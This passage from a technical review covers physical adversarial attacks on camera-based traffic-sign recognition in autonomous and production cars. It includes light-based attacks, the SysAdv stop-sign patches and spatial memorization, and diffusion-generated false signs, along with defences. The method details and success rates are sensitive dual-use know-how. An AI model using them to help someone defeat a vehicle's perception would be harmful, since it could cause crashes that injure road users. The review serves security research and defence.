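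Attacks with light also have constraints that stickers do not. The equipment needs power and a hiding place near the road, and in the driving tests the laser and the infrared lamp stood within 3 metres of the sign. The attacker has to aim accurately, and GhostStripe can attack only one approaching car at a time. The main constraint is sunlight, which can overpower the attacker's light. The "daytime" infrared tests took place at about 1% of the brightness of direct sunlight. Printed patterns still work in direct sunlight, though less well, and stickers also work on cameras that block infrared.

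The four sign experiments also measured only whether the network gave a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues wanted to find out whether the misreadings could cause an accident but knew of no public driving software that acts on signs seen by its camera.

### Filters, shutters and software checks

An infrared filter is the most direct defence against the laser, the lamp and the spinning display. Kühr and colleagues filmed the same attack with and without a filter, using the same type of image sensor. Two classifiers misclassified every frame filmed without the filter. They classified every filtered frame correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%, because the display no longer appeared in the picture.

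Infrared filters worsen a camera's vision in the dark, including of lane markings, which is why some manufacturers leave them out. Fitting them to cars already on the road would also be expensive. Zimmer and colleagues tried putting infrared-absorbing film on the signs instead, but it made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. Neither measure would stop GhostStripe, whose lamp uses visible colours.

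A carmaker could counter the stripes with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, or a sensor that exposes the rows in random order and so scatters the pattern. Guo and colleagues discuss both but tested neither, and both require new and more expensive cameras. Longer exposures would blur the stripes with existing hardware, but they would also blur everything else when the car moves, which is why car cameras usually use exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second.

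For pulsed light, Domeke and colleagues propose comparing the exposures before merging them and dropping any that does not match the others. In a night-time test with three exposures, their method found the corrupted one in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The typical error in image brightness fell from 60% to 13%. They tested the method only in their own software, and a manufacturer would have to build it into a commercial camera. The attack does not apply to sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment.

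Other defences check the finished image for traces of the attack. Laser light reflected from a rough surface has a grainy texture called speckle, and Sato and colleagues wrote a detector that looks for this grain in the false colours the attack is expected to produce. It caught 72 of 75 attacked images by day, with two false alarms, and 69 of 75 at night, with five false alarms. An attack from the following year avoided this detector because it used an ordinary infrared lamp, whose light has no strong speckle.

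Zimmer and colleagues' own defence counts the separate shapes on a sign, since their mosaics add many. It missed about 2% of attacks with a stationary camera but 25% with a moving one, because distant signs were too small to divide into shapes reliably. They chose the detection threshold using the same images they tested it on, so it could perform worse on new roads. General-purpose defences were less effective. Smoothing the image or training the classifier on attacked examples only cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 95% to 62–68%.

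Kühr and colleagues detect attacks by looking for a magenta fringe around overexposed areas. Their check raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images, but its detection rate on attacked images ranged from 55% to 99%, depending on the sign and the size of the display. The fringe colour differs between sensors, so each camera model would need its own version of the check.

Sato and colleagues also tried PatchCleanser, a certified defence that covers parts of an image in turn and checks whether the label stays the same. On a speed limit sign, covering a digit can change the correct answer or leave it undecidable. Even without an attack, PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 13% of images on average. With the laser spot, the figure was 54%, but the spot in that test was slightly larger than the patch size the defence was set to handle, so its guarantee did not apply.

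## From a missed sign to a missed stop: tests with a whole driving system

The experiments with printed signs and light mostly measured only the output of a detector or classifier. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car would run a stop sign that a patch hides from its detector, once tracking, planning and braking are included. They tried earlier attacks on a simulated car at 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The best of these attacks had a per-frame success rate of 71%, yet the car never crossed the stop line.

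### Why a tracker tolerates missed frames

The main reason is the tracker, as Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. A tracker stores an estimate of each object's position and speed. In each new frame, it predicts where the object's box should be and matches that prediction with an overlapping detection. It starts a track only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a match. Commonly recommended values at 30 frames a second are 6 frames for H and 60 for R, or 0.2 and 2 seconds.

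To erase a sign that the system is already tracking, an attack would have to hide it in 60 consecutive frames. If the attack hides the sign in 98% of frames and its failures fall at random, the chance of this is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. With a 90% success rate, the chance is about 0.2%. These figures are rough because real failures cluster at certain distances.

Jia and colleagues designed an attack that moves the detected box around a vehicle slightly to one side instead of erasing it. The tracker uses the moved box to estimate the vehicle's motion, so it registers a sideways movement and keeps following the wrong course after the attack ends. In digital tests on 20 driving clips, this took two or three attacked frames on average.

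In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three stop-sign attacks on a complete simulated driving system at 10 to 30 mph (16 to 48 km/h). The RP2 stickers never made the car cross the stop line. SIB also failed, but the researchers could not reproduce its stickers and simulated its published success rates instead. ShapeShifter's printed sign made the car cross the line only at 10 mph, even though the sign went undetected in over 90% of frames within the last 10 metres at every speed.

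The tracker in these tests deleted a sign after two seconds without a detection. At 10 mph the car covers 9 metres in that time, and ShapeShifter could hide the sign for that long. At 30 mph it covers 27 metres, so a detection from much further away was enough to keep the sign in memory until the car had to brake.

### One approach, frame by frame

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with the attacks on them, placed them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away. They ran the detectors on the videos and measured how often each one found the sign in each 5-metre stretch. They then simulated the drive in a simulator called SVL. When the sign was in view, the software randomly kept or dropped the detection to match the detection rate measured at that distance. The detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard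 controllers for speed and steering.

A car travelling at 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, moves 0.78 metres between frames if its software looks for signs 20 times a second. Under hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 20 metres to stop (v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration). The tracker must therefore be tracking the sign before the car is 20 metres from the stop line. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector YOLO v5 found the sign, assuming the sign and the stop line are at the same place. FTE is an attack from 2022, and SysAdv is Wang and colleagues' improved version of it.

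| Distance | Frames at 35 mph | Unaltered sign | FTE | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | about 6 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | about 6 | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | about 6 | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | about 6 | 99% | 88% | 7% |
| 15–20 m | about 6 | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |

Suppose the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track and 40 misses in a row to delete it. With an unaltered sign, the car will almost certainly have a track by the 25-metre point. FTE delays this, but the detector still finds the sign in 88% of frames between 25 and 20 metres. The car captures about six frames over that distance, so the tracker is likely to get four detections in a row just in time for the car to stop. With SysAdv, four in a row are almost impossible before the car is too close to stop.

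The 40-miss rule also makes a sign's track hard to remove once it has started. At 35 mph, the car travels 31 metres in 40 frames. To lose the track by the 20-metre point, the detector would have to miss the sign from 51 metres onwards, and YOLO v5 cannot detect even an unaltered sign from that far away. The attacker's only practical chance is therefore to stop the track from starting.

### How the earlier attacks fared

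Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of three speeds. The per-frame success rates were 71% for RP2 on YOLO v2, 53% for both SIB and FTE on YOLO v3, 41% for FTE on YOLO v5 and 5% for SIB on Faster R-CNN. None of the five made the car cross the stop line.

The 71% figure overstates what RP2 achieved. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five furthest, YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The low rate for SIB on Faster R-CNN may understate how well that attack works, because the original stickers targeted a differently trained version of the network.

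The control runs are also in some doubt. This test's results list no violations for unaltered signs at any speed. In their later tests, Wang and colleagues include only cases in which the car always obeyed the unaltered sign, and they leave out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. A car using either detector would apparently run some stop signs without any attack at the speeds left out for it.

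### Two design faults

Wang and colleagues traced the failures to the views attackers used to compute their patterns. Attackers averaged over many sizes of the sign in the image, as in expectation over transformation, and weighted every size equally, but a car sees some sizes more often than others. In a simple camera model, a sign of real width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels.

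Suppose a sign is 20 pixels wide at 40 metres. It is then 40 pixels wide at 20 metres, 80 at 10 metres and 160 at 5 metres. If a car drives those 35 metres at constant speed, the sign is 20 to 40 pixels wide for the first 20 metres, or 57% of the frames. An attacker who samples widths evenly from 20 to 160 pixels takes only 14% of the training views from that range, and 57% from the range of 80 to 160 pixels, which accounts for only 14% of the frames.

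For the general case, let the car start at distance D₀ and drive at speed v with a camera taking η frames a second. By the time the sign is s pixels wide, the camera has taken

F = (η/v)(D₀ − fL/s)

frames. The derivative, dF/ds = ηfL/(vs²), gives the number of frames per pixel of width. It falls with the square of s, so SysAdv samples each size with a probability proportional to 1/s².

The other fault was that attackers chose the range of sizes without considering how the car brakes. Hiding a sign makes no difference once the car is too close to stop, or while it is too far away to detect the sign. SysAdv uses only the distances in between, which Wang and colleagues call the system-critical range.

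A narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In a purely simulated test of RP2, patterns computed for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide had an average success rate of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for those computed for 30 to 416 pixels. The pattern computed for the wide range hid the sign in 99% of frames at 4 to 5 metres, where it was too late to matter, but in at most 6% between 5 and 20 metres.

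### What SysAdv achieved

The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line, with ten runs for each entry.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size weights only | New range only | SysAdv (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
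| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

SysAdv raised the violation rate from zero to about 70% on average. The three attacks' average per-frame success rate rose much less, from 55% to 74%, but in the system-critical range it more than doubled, from 31% to 69%. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the violation rate, though. Even ten violations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and none in ten with a true rate of about 30%.

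FTE with SysAdv worked better at higher speeds, the opposite of ShapeShifter. A faster car has to start braking further away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. At 25 mph the car can wait to brake until it is about 10 metres from the sign, and YOLO v5 still detected the sign in 96% of frames between 10 and 15 metres. The attack failed at that speed until the researchers added a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, and even then it succeeded in only one of ten runs.

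Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and how hard the car braked, using FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph. Apollo's tracker deletes a sign after only six misses, and the tracker in Autoware, another open driving system, deletes it after five. With hard braking, the original attack still never worked. With gentler braking at 3.4 metres per second squared, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's settings and 50% with Autoware's. SysAdv averaged 98% across all the settings.

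The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car depends partly on how the car brakes. But when the car brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 detects even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres. The comparison includes no runs with an unaltered sign, so the attack may not have caused all of the violations.

Two other results show that older attacks can sometimes affect a complete system. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a pattern that hides the wearer from the detector. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a SysAdv version. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car drove at 85 km/h until it detected a stop sign with enough confidence, then braked. It stopped for a normal sign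 but drove past an altered one. At that speed a car needs about 46 metres to stop under hard braking, so a short delay in detection is enough to take it past the sign.

Distance matters for appearing attacks too. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested false stop signs on Shen and colleagues' platform. The DiffSign pattern stopped the simulated car in all ten runs, while SIB's poster and two versions of another attack never did. On real video, SIB's poster worked only from about 15 metres away, even on the detector it targeted, while DiffSign worked from about 30. The detector therefore detected DiffSign's false sign early enough, and in enough frames, for the planner to respond.

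SysAdv is a white-box attack, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on a real self-driving car. To test a defence, researchers later fixed a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away (*AdROD*, 2026). In this test, they recorded whether the detector found the sign, not whether a car braked.

### Pedestrians who look like a stop sign

A pattern on a pedestrian's clothes can move with the car and stay in view for longer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA in *Dynamic Deception*. They hid an adversarial stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, which has roughly the colour and shape of a stop sign. They generated the pattern using YOLO v5, which misidentified the altered flower as a stop sign in 33% of test images and the ordinary flower in 0.7%.

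The researchers needed a driving model that reliably stops at stop signs. Of the 27 they considered, only SimLingo did. It uses a language model to interpret the camera image, so they could count how often its text output reported a stop sign. They chose a junction, removed its stop sign and put pedestrians there instead.

The car stopped when the researchers put the flower on a signpost or on an unrealistically large pedestrian, but the print on a normal T-shirt was too small. So they split the picture between two people and placed the person on the left slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's view. In some runs, the pair also walked along the pavement at about the speed of the car and stopped before the junction.

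| Pedestrians | Shirts | Stop-sign reports per run | Runs in which the car stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, standing | Adversarial flower | 18.2 | 0 of 10 |
| One, moving | Adversarial flower | 11.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, standing | No picture | 21.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, standing | Adversarial flower | 25.8 | 0 of 10 |
| Two, moving | No picture | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |
| Two, moving | Ordinary flower | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
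| Two, moving | Adversarial flower | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |

The standing pair with the adversarial flower produced more false reports per run than the moving pair, but the car never stopped for them. Many of these reports had little to do with the print, since SimLingo also reported a stop sign about 22 times per run when the standing pair wore shirts with no picture, and six times when nobody was there, apparently because it associates junctions with stop signs.

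Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that the moving pair kept the pattern in view, so the car slowed repeatedly and was already close to stopping when it reached the junction. The pedestrians may also have made the car more cautious. To separate the two effects, the researchers counted a stop only if SimLingo was reporting a stop sign rather than a pedestrian at the time.

The evidence that movement matters is fairly good. If movement made no difference, a gap as large as five stops against none would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. The evidence that the adversarial pattern matters is weak. A gap as large as five stops against three with the ordinary flower would arise by chance about 65% of the time, and one as large as five against one with no picture about 14% of the time. The car may have been reacting mainly to something large and red. The attack also works only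 on a slow car, because the pedestrians have to keep up with it.

### What simulation leaves out

Tests with real cars are expensive and dangerous, and Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for one self-driving research vehicle. To check their simulator, they drove towards a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence with its confidence in a simulated approach. The correlation averaged 0.75. This is reasonable support for simulating the detector's output, but the check covered only one attack at one low speed and did not test braking.

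Wang and colleagues used detection rates from real video instead of simulated images, but they treated each frame within a 5-metre stretch as independent. Real errors cluster, which makes both long runs of misses, which help the attacker, and runs of four detections, which help the car, more likely. Their videos were also taken with phones on sunny days, so they don't cover rain, darkness or the properties of a car's own camera.

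Tests on a physical vehicle confirm that detector scores are a poor guide to how well the vehicle drives. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), researchers disturbed a vehicle's camera and lidar data in ways not designed as attacks. One camera disturbance ended in a collision 96% of the way through the route, although the model's measured errors were small. Some lidar disturbances caused large detection errors but no driving failure, while others caused driving failures despite small detection errors.

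The outcome also depends on software that a simulation may not include. Shen and colleagues point out that a system can combine detections with a map that lists stop signs. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that steering controllers and GPS-based rules can override a fooled network. In their 2024 study of production cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that many cars on sale also use spatial memorization, so a hiding attack has to prevent every detection that could store the sign. A simulated tracker that drops a sign after five or six missed frames is much easier to defeat.

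## Tests on cars on sale, 2024–2026: hidden signs and false signs

Simulated driving systems leave out the software that carmakers ship, and before 2024 researchers had tried computed patterns on only a few production cars, one model at a time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs and no knowledge of the car's network. Two later studies tested several cars, with nearly opposite results. In the first, published in 2024, patches meant to hide a sign mostly failed, and the dashboard still showed the correct sign. In the second, from November 2025, cars displayed nonexistent signs in 97% of runs.

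### FTE and a single 2021 car

One of the hiding attacks in the 2024 study was FTE, named after the paper that introduced it, *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). In that paper, Jia, Lu and colleagues attacked a YOLO v5 detector that they had trained on TT100K, a data set of Chinese road scenes. Their main target was the 40 km/h limit sign, which often stands on motorway exit ramps.

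YOLO v5 produces 25,200 boxes for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels, and most of them have nothing to do with the sign. For the hiding attack, Jia and colleagues keep only boxes that closely overlap the sign and take the ten with the highest confidence P. They then minimise the average of

1/(1 − P)

plus a penalty on the size of the change. A box with 90% confidence contributes 10 to this average, one with 50% contributes 2, and one with 10% contributes 1.1. The optimisation therefore works mainly on the boxes most likely to reveal the sign. In a misreading attack, the researchers keep P high, so that the detector still reports a sign, and lower the probability of the correct label.

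They also blurred the training views and varied their resolution to imitate a car's camera. In 80% of the views, the sign filled between a tenth and half of the picture's width, because the optimisation often failed to settle on a pattern when the sign was small. SysAdv later favoured the small sizes that a car's camera sees for longest.

The table gives per-frame success rates. The YOLO v5 results come from a car driving at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day, and the others from a separate transfer test at 0 to 30 metres.

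| Goal | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the 40 km/h sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Make a 5 km/h sign appear | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Make the 40 sign read as anything else | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Make the 40 sign read as 60 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

The hiding attack transferred well between detectors, but all five had been trained on the same images. An attacker would not have that advantage against a carmaker's network. When the researchers raised the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres, the success rate for making 40 read as 60 rose from 3% to 57% at distances of 25 to 30 metres but fell by 45 percentage points within 10 metres.

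Jia and colleagues then drove a new 2021 car of an unnamed make past three signs. The car reads only speed limits, and it displays a limit only after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after the unaltered sign, but not after the sign with the hiding pattern or the one with the misreading pattern. They do not report the number of runs. They counted each attack as a success if the car did not display the correct limit, so the test does not show whether the car misread the sign with the misreading pattern or missed it.

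### Four cars and 30 combinations

For their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues looked for hiding attacks that had already transferred to an unknown model in physical tests. They found three: RP2, SIB and FTE. They computed each attack for the American stop sign and 25 mph (40 km/h) speed limit sign on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

They tested the printed signs on four car models from leading brands in the United States. To avoid exposing a manufacturer, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested. They estimate that their set-up represents at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the country in 2023.

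The researchers ran three attacks on each of two surrogate models, which gave six altered signs of each type. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, which corresponds to five sign-reading functions across the four cars, since not every car reads both types. They drove each combination three times and counted the attack as a failure if the dashboard showed the correct sign.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each in all three runs. Both targeted the stop sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

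The original papers counted results by frame, while Wang and colleagues counted them by whole drive. Part of the gap between their results would therefore exist even if the patches had worked as well on the cars' networks as on the researchers' own networks.

The result for the one vulnerable car is still worrying. Two of the six altered stop signs never appeared on its display, which Wang and colleagues consider a worse result than research models gave under the same kind of attack. But an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another. Jia and colleagues had hidden a speed limit sign from their 2021 car, yet in the new tests none of the attacks, including FTE, reliably hid the 25 mph sign from any car.

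Three runs are too few to measure the success rate of a single combination. A combination that succeeded in all three could still have a true success rate of about 30%, and one that failed in all three could have a rate of about 70%. The general finding is better supported because it is based on 28 failed combinations.

The researchers drove only at 5 mph (8 km/h), at a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. At that speed a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with less than three seconds at 25 mph. This gave each camera far more chances to detect the sign than it would have on a road, so the tests may understate how well hiding attacks work in traffic.

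Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in the university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) that a computer with a graphics card, a colour printer and free software would be enough to "foil TSR systems in autonomous vehicles". The equipment is cheap, but most of the signs the researchers made with it did not work, so an attacker would need luck or a car of the same model to practise on.

### A sign remembered for a minute

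To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a detected sign in memory. They put a stop sign in a car's view for one to three seconds, then hid it. Sixty seconds later, three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An ordinary tracker would have deleted it within about three seconds.

Wang and colleagues found that the cars tie the memory to the sign's location, rather than to a long timer, which could produce the same result. They call this spatial memorization.

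This design makes sense even without an attacker. A lorry may block the view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the car should still stop. There is less reason to drop a sign from tracking when it disappears from view than to drop a vehicle, because the vehicle may have turned off while the sign stays in place.

The memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to make a false one appear. Suppose a pattern fails in every frame of the first half of an approach and works in every frame of the second half. If both halves have the same number of frames, its per-frame success rate is 50%. A pattern meant to hide a real sign would always fail, because the car detects the sign in the first half and keeps it in memory. A pattern meant to make a false sign appear would always succeed, because the car detects the false sign in the second half and keeps it in memory.

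### Two measures for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas. Let t be the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign and v its speed. The car covers the distance vt in that time, so an approach of length d contains

m = d/(vt)

segments, each of which gives the car one chance to memorise the sign. Let f₁ be the attack's success rate in the first segment, f₂ its rate in the second, and so on.

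A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because a single failure puts the real sign into memory. Its success rate over the whole approach is

H = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. The chance of failure in the first segment is 1 − f₁, so its success rate over the whole approach is

A = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

Suppose a car needs half a second to memorise a sign and drives at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. It travels 5.6 metres in that time, so a 28-metre approach contains five segments of that length. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time in each segment, a hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works on 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches. An appearing attack, which must succeed in only one, works on 96.9%.

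| Segments, each with a 50% rate | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the same rates, hiding a sign can never be easier than making a false one appear. H is at most the smallest segment rate, because multiplying by a rate of at most 1 cannot increase the product. A is at least the largest segment rate, because another segment cannot reduce the chance of success. With two or more segments, H and A are equal only if the attack always works or never does.

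Under the same formulas, an attack is less likely to hide a sign from a slower car. At 5 mph, the car in the example has 25 segments of about 1.1 metres, compared with five segments at 25 mph. An attack with a 90% success rate in each segment would hide the sign on 59% of approaches at 25 mph but on only 7% at 5 mph. Some patches that failed in the parking structure might therefore have worked on a street.

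This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because multiplying the rates treats the segments as independent, whereas real errors cluster. In the extreme case, a pattern might work in every segment of half the approaches and in no segment of the other half, perhaps because of the light. Hiding and appearing attacks would then both succeed 50% of the time, however many segments there were. Clustered errors therefore make it easier to hide a sign, and harder to plant a false one, than independent errors would.

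A carmaker could make false signs harder to plant by requiring the car to detect a sign for longer before memorising it, but this would make real signs easier to hide. If the change reduced an approach from six segments to three, and each attack had a 50% success rate in each segment, the overall success rate would fall from 98.4% to 87.5% for an appearing attack and rise from 1.6% to 12.5% for a hiding attack.

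### What happens to the published success rates

Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks with the two formulas. RP2, computed with full knowledge of the detector, hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but on only 6.6% of whole approaches. A drop this large could occur even if the attack worked equally well in every segment, since a constant rate of 56.8%, multiplied across segments, gives 10.4% over four segments and 5.9% over five.

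Hiding attacks transferred to an unknown research model succeeded over the car's whole approach to the sign about 13% of the time. These figures are estimates rather than measurements on cars, because they combine results from detectors the researchers ran themselves with a model of the car's memory.

The recalculation also affects which improvements look worthwhile. Wang and colleagues found that one change to an attack raised the per-frame rate by more than 20 percentage points but the rate over a whole approach by only one. Mid-range gains do little for a hiding attack. If an attacker raises the rate in each of five segments from 30% to 50%, the rate for the whole approach rises only from 0.2% to 3.1%.

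The ranking of attacks can reverse when success is measured per approach instead of per frame. In the FTE driving test, hiding a sign worked in 96.5% of frames and making one appear worked in 60.5%. If those rates held in each of five independent segments of an approach, the hiding attack would work in all five on 84% of approaches, and the appearing attack would work in at least one on 99%.

Applying the formulas to a new attack requires its success rate at each distance. Ji and colleagues ran all their edge-patch tests from within 1.5 metres, so the results cannot show whether a car would have memorised the sign before getting that close.

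### Pictures that a detector takes for a stop sign

An attacker could fool cars with a copy of a real sign, but drivers would see it too, and someone would probably report it. Researchers therefore look for pictures that a detector identifies as a traffic sign but a person does not.

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* that ordinary image generators produce such pictures without any optimisation. These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave a picture that matches a written prompt.

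Sato, Yue and colleagues prompted a diffusion model to generate stop signs with the wrong shape, colour, text or pattern, a method they named the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack. Their project page, *NDD Attack*, lists prompts such as one for a blue square stop sign with the word "hello" and checkerboard paint.

They gave the pictures to five detectors trained on COCO. When the prompt changed only the text, the detectors still found a stop sign in 88% of the pictures from DeepFloyd IF, one of the three generators. When the prompt changed all four features, the detectors found one in 32% of DeepFloyd IF's pictures, 28% of Stable Diffusion 2's and 6% of DALL-E 2's.

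The researchers also asked 82 people whether they saw a stop sign in some of the pictures. Only 7% of the answers were yes for the DeepFloyd pictures with changed text, compared with 65% for photographs of real stop signs. The low figure for real signs means the participants were either strict or inattentive, but the comparison still suggests that people rely heavily on the word "STOP" and that detectors do not.

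Sato and colleagues suspected that the generators reproduce subtle features that networks use and people do not notice. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images altered to remove such features. Both recognized 93% of normal generated stop signs. Of the pictures with all four features changed, the ordinary classifier still labeled 78% as stop signs and the other labeled 61%. The subtle features therefore seem to contribute to this result but cannot fully explain it, because the second classifier also recognized most of the pictures as stop signs.

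Sato and colleagues printed 11 pictures on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and held them in front of the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed eight of them (73%) as stop signs. The researchers had chosen pictures that scored highly on their own detectors, especially YOLO v5, so the 73% rate does not apply to randomly generated pictures. The attack also became less reliable when the distance changed, so they doubted that it posed an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

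### How DiffSign steers the image generator

The NDD attack leaves the result to chance, since nothing tells the generator whether a detector accepts the picture. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the paper that introduced DiffSign, adds this feedback. Its method has four steps:

1. The attacker writes a prompt that combines the target sign with something else, such as a stop sign with a ghost painted on it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates a picture.
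2. A YOLO v5 detector searches the picture for the target sign. If it finds one, the software crops the picture to that area. Without this step, the optimisation tends to produce extra signs in the background, which are useless on a poster.
3. The software pastes the cropped picture into street scenes and varies its appearance to imitate different views. It then calculates how far the picture is from meeting two goals, one for the detector and one for human observers.
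4. The software adjusts the generator's starting noise and part of its text input, generates the picture again and repeats the process.

The detector part of the loss uses the boxes that best match the poster's position. A box whose score s for the target sign is below the detection threshold T adds (T − s)² to the loss, and a box above the threshold adds nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a box scoring 0.3 adds 0.04. The optimisation therefore stops raising a box's score once the detector would accept it, and can work on the others.

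The second goal is to keep the picture from looking like a traffic sign. The researchers remove the words "stop sign" from the prompt, leaving only the ghost, and use CLIP to compare the picture with the remaining text. CLIP is a network that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when an image and a text match. The loss falls as the picture matches the ghost more closely.

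In digital tests on stop signs, the success rate was 82.2% with both goals and 0.9% without the detector goal. Without the goal of making the sign harder for people to recognise, the rate rose to 88.6%, but many of the pictures then contained the word "STOP".

The software changes the starting noise instead of individual pixels, so the result looks more like an illustration than like the coloured speckle of older attacks. Computing it took 27 minutes on the researchers' hardware, compared with 47 for SIB and 63 for FTE.

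The generator reproduces American stop signs well but not Chinese speed limit signs. For the speed limit signs, the researchers started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign and used the prompt to replace part of it, for example the number with a robot. This raised the success rate in the digital tests from 14.6% to 82.5%.

### From posters to production cars

DiffSign tested printed posters measuring 60 by 60 cm, filmed from up to 30 metres away. The average success rate was 83.3%, but the rates for the two signs differed widely.

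| Light | Stop sign | 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny, about 18,000 lux | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy, about 7,000 lux | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night, about 80 lux | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The speed limit posters may have worked better because they started from a real sign and could keep more of its appearance.

DiffSign transferred much better than the older appearing attacks. In 1,000 simulated scenes, its stop-sign pictures fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. SIB's poster averaged 17.0%. It fooled the detector it was designed for 98.6% of the time and the others between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. NDD pictures averaged 15.3% without the word "STOP" and 45.8% with it. The NDD rates are far below those Sato and colleagues reported, probably in part because the signs in these scenes were only 60 to 150 pixels wide.

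In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one. When asked whether the picture was likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes, compared with 12% to 18% for SIB, FTE and the NDD pictures without the word.

The team then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters on a sunny afternoon. One of the cars does not recognize stop signs, so they mainly used the 5 km/h limit and added a "children crossing" warning sign in tests of the other car. They placed the posters straight ahead or to one side and made ten runs for each arrangement. Someone in the back seat watched the displays and counted a run as a success if the false sign appeared. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory, as Wang and colleagues had recommended.

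The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs, which is a system-level success. The researchers did not report whether either car slowed down, and they did not test a false stop sign on a production car. Their evidence for unnecessary stops comes only from simulation.

### Whether memory explains the difference

The two studies report success rates of 6.67% for hiding signs and 97% for making them appear. Spatial memorization alone could in principle produce this gap. If an attack had a 58% chance of success in each of five independent segments, it would hide a sign on 6.6% of approaches and make one appear on 98.7%, close to the measured rates.

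But the results of the four-car study do not fit this explanation. If every attack had the same 6.7% chance on each drive, the six expected successes in 90 drives would be scattered across the combinations. Instead, two combinations succeeded three times out of three and the other 28 failed every time. Success must depend heavily on the combination of pattern and car. Many of the patches may not have transferred to the cars' networks, in which case they would have failed even without any memory.

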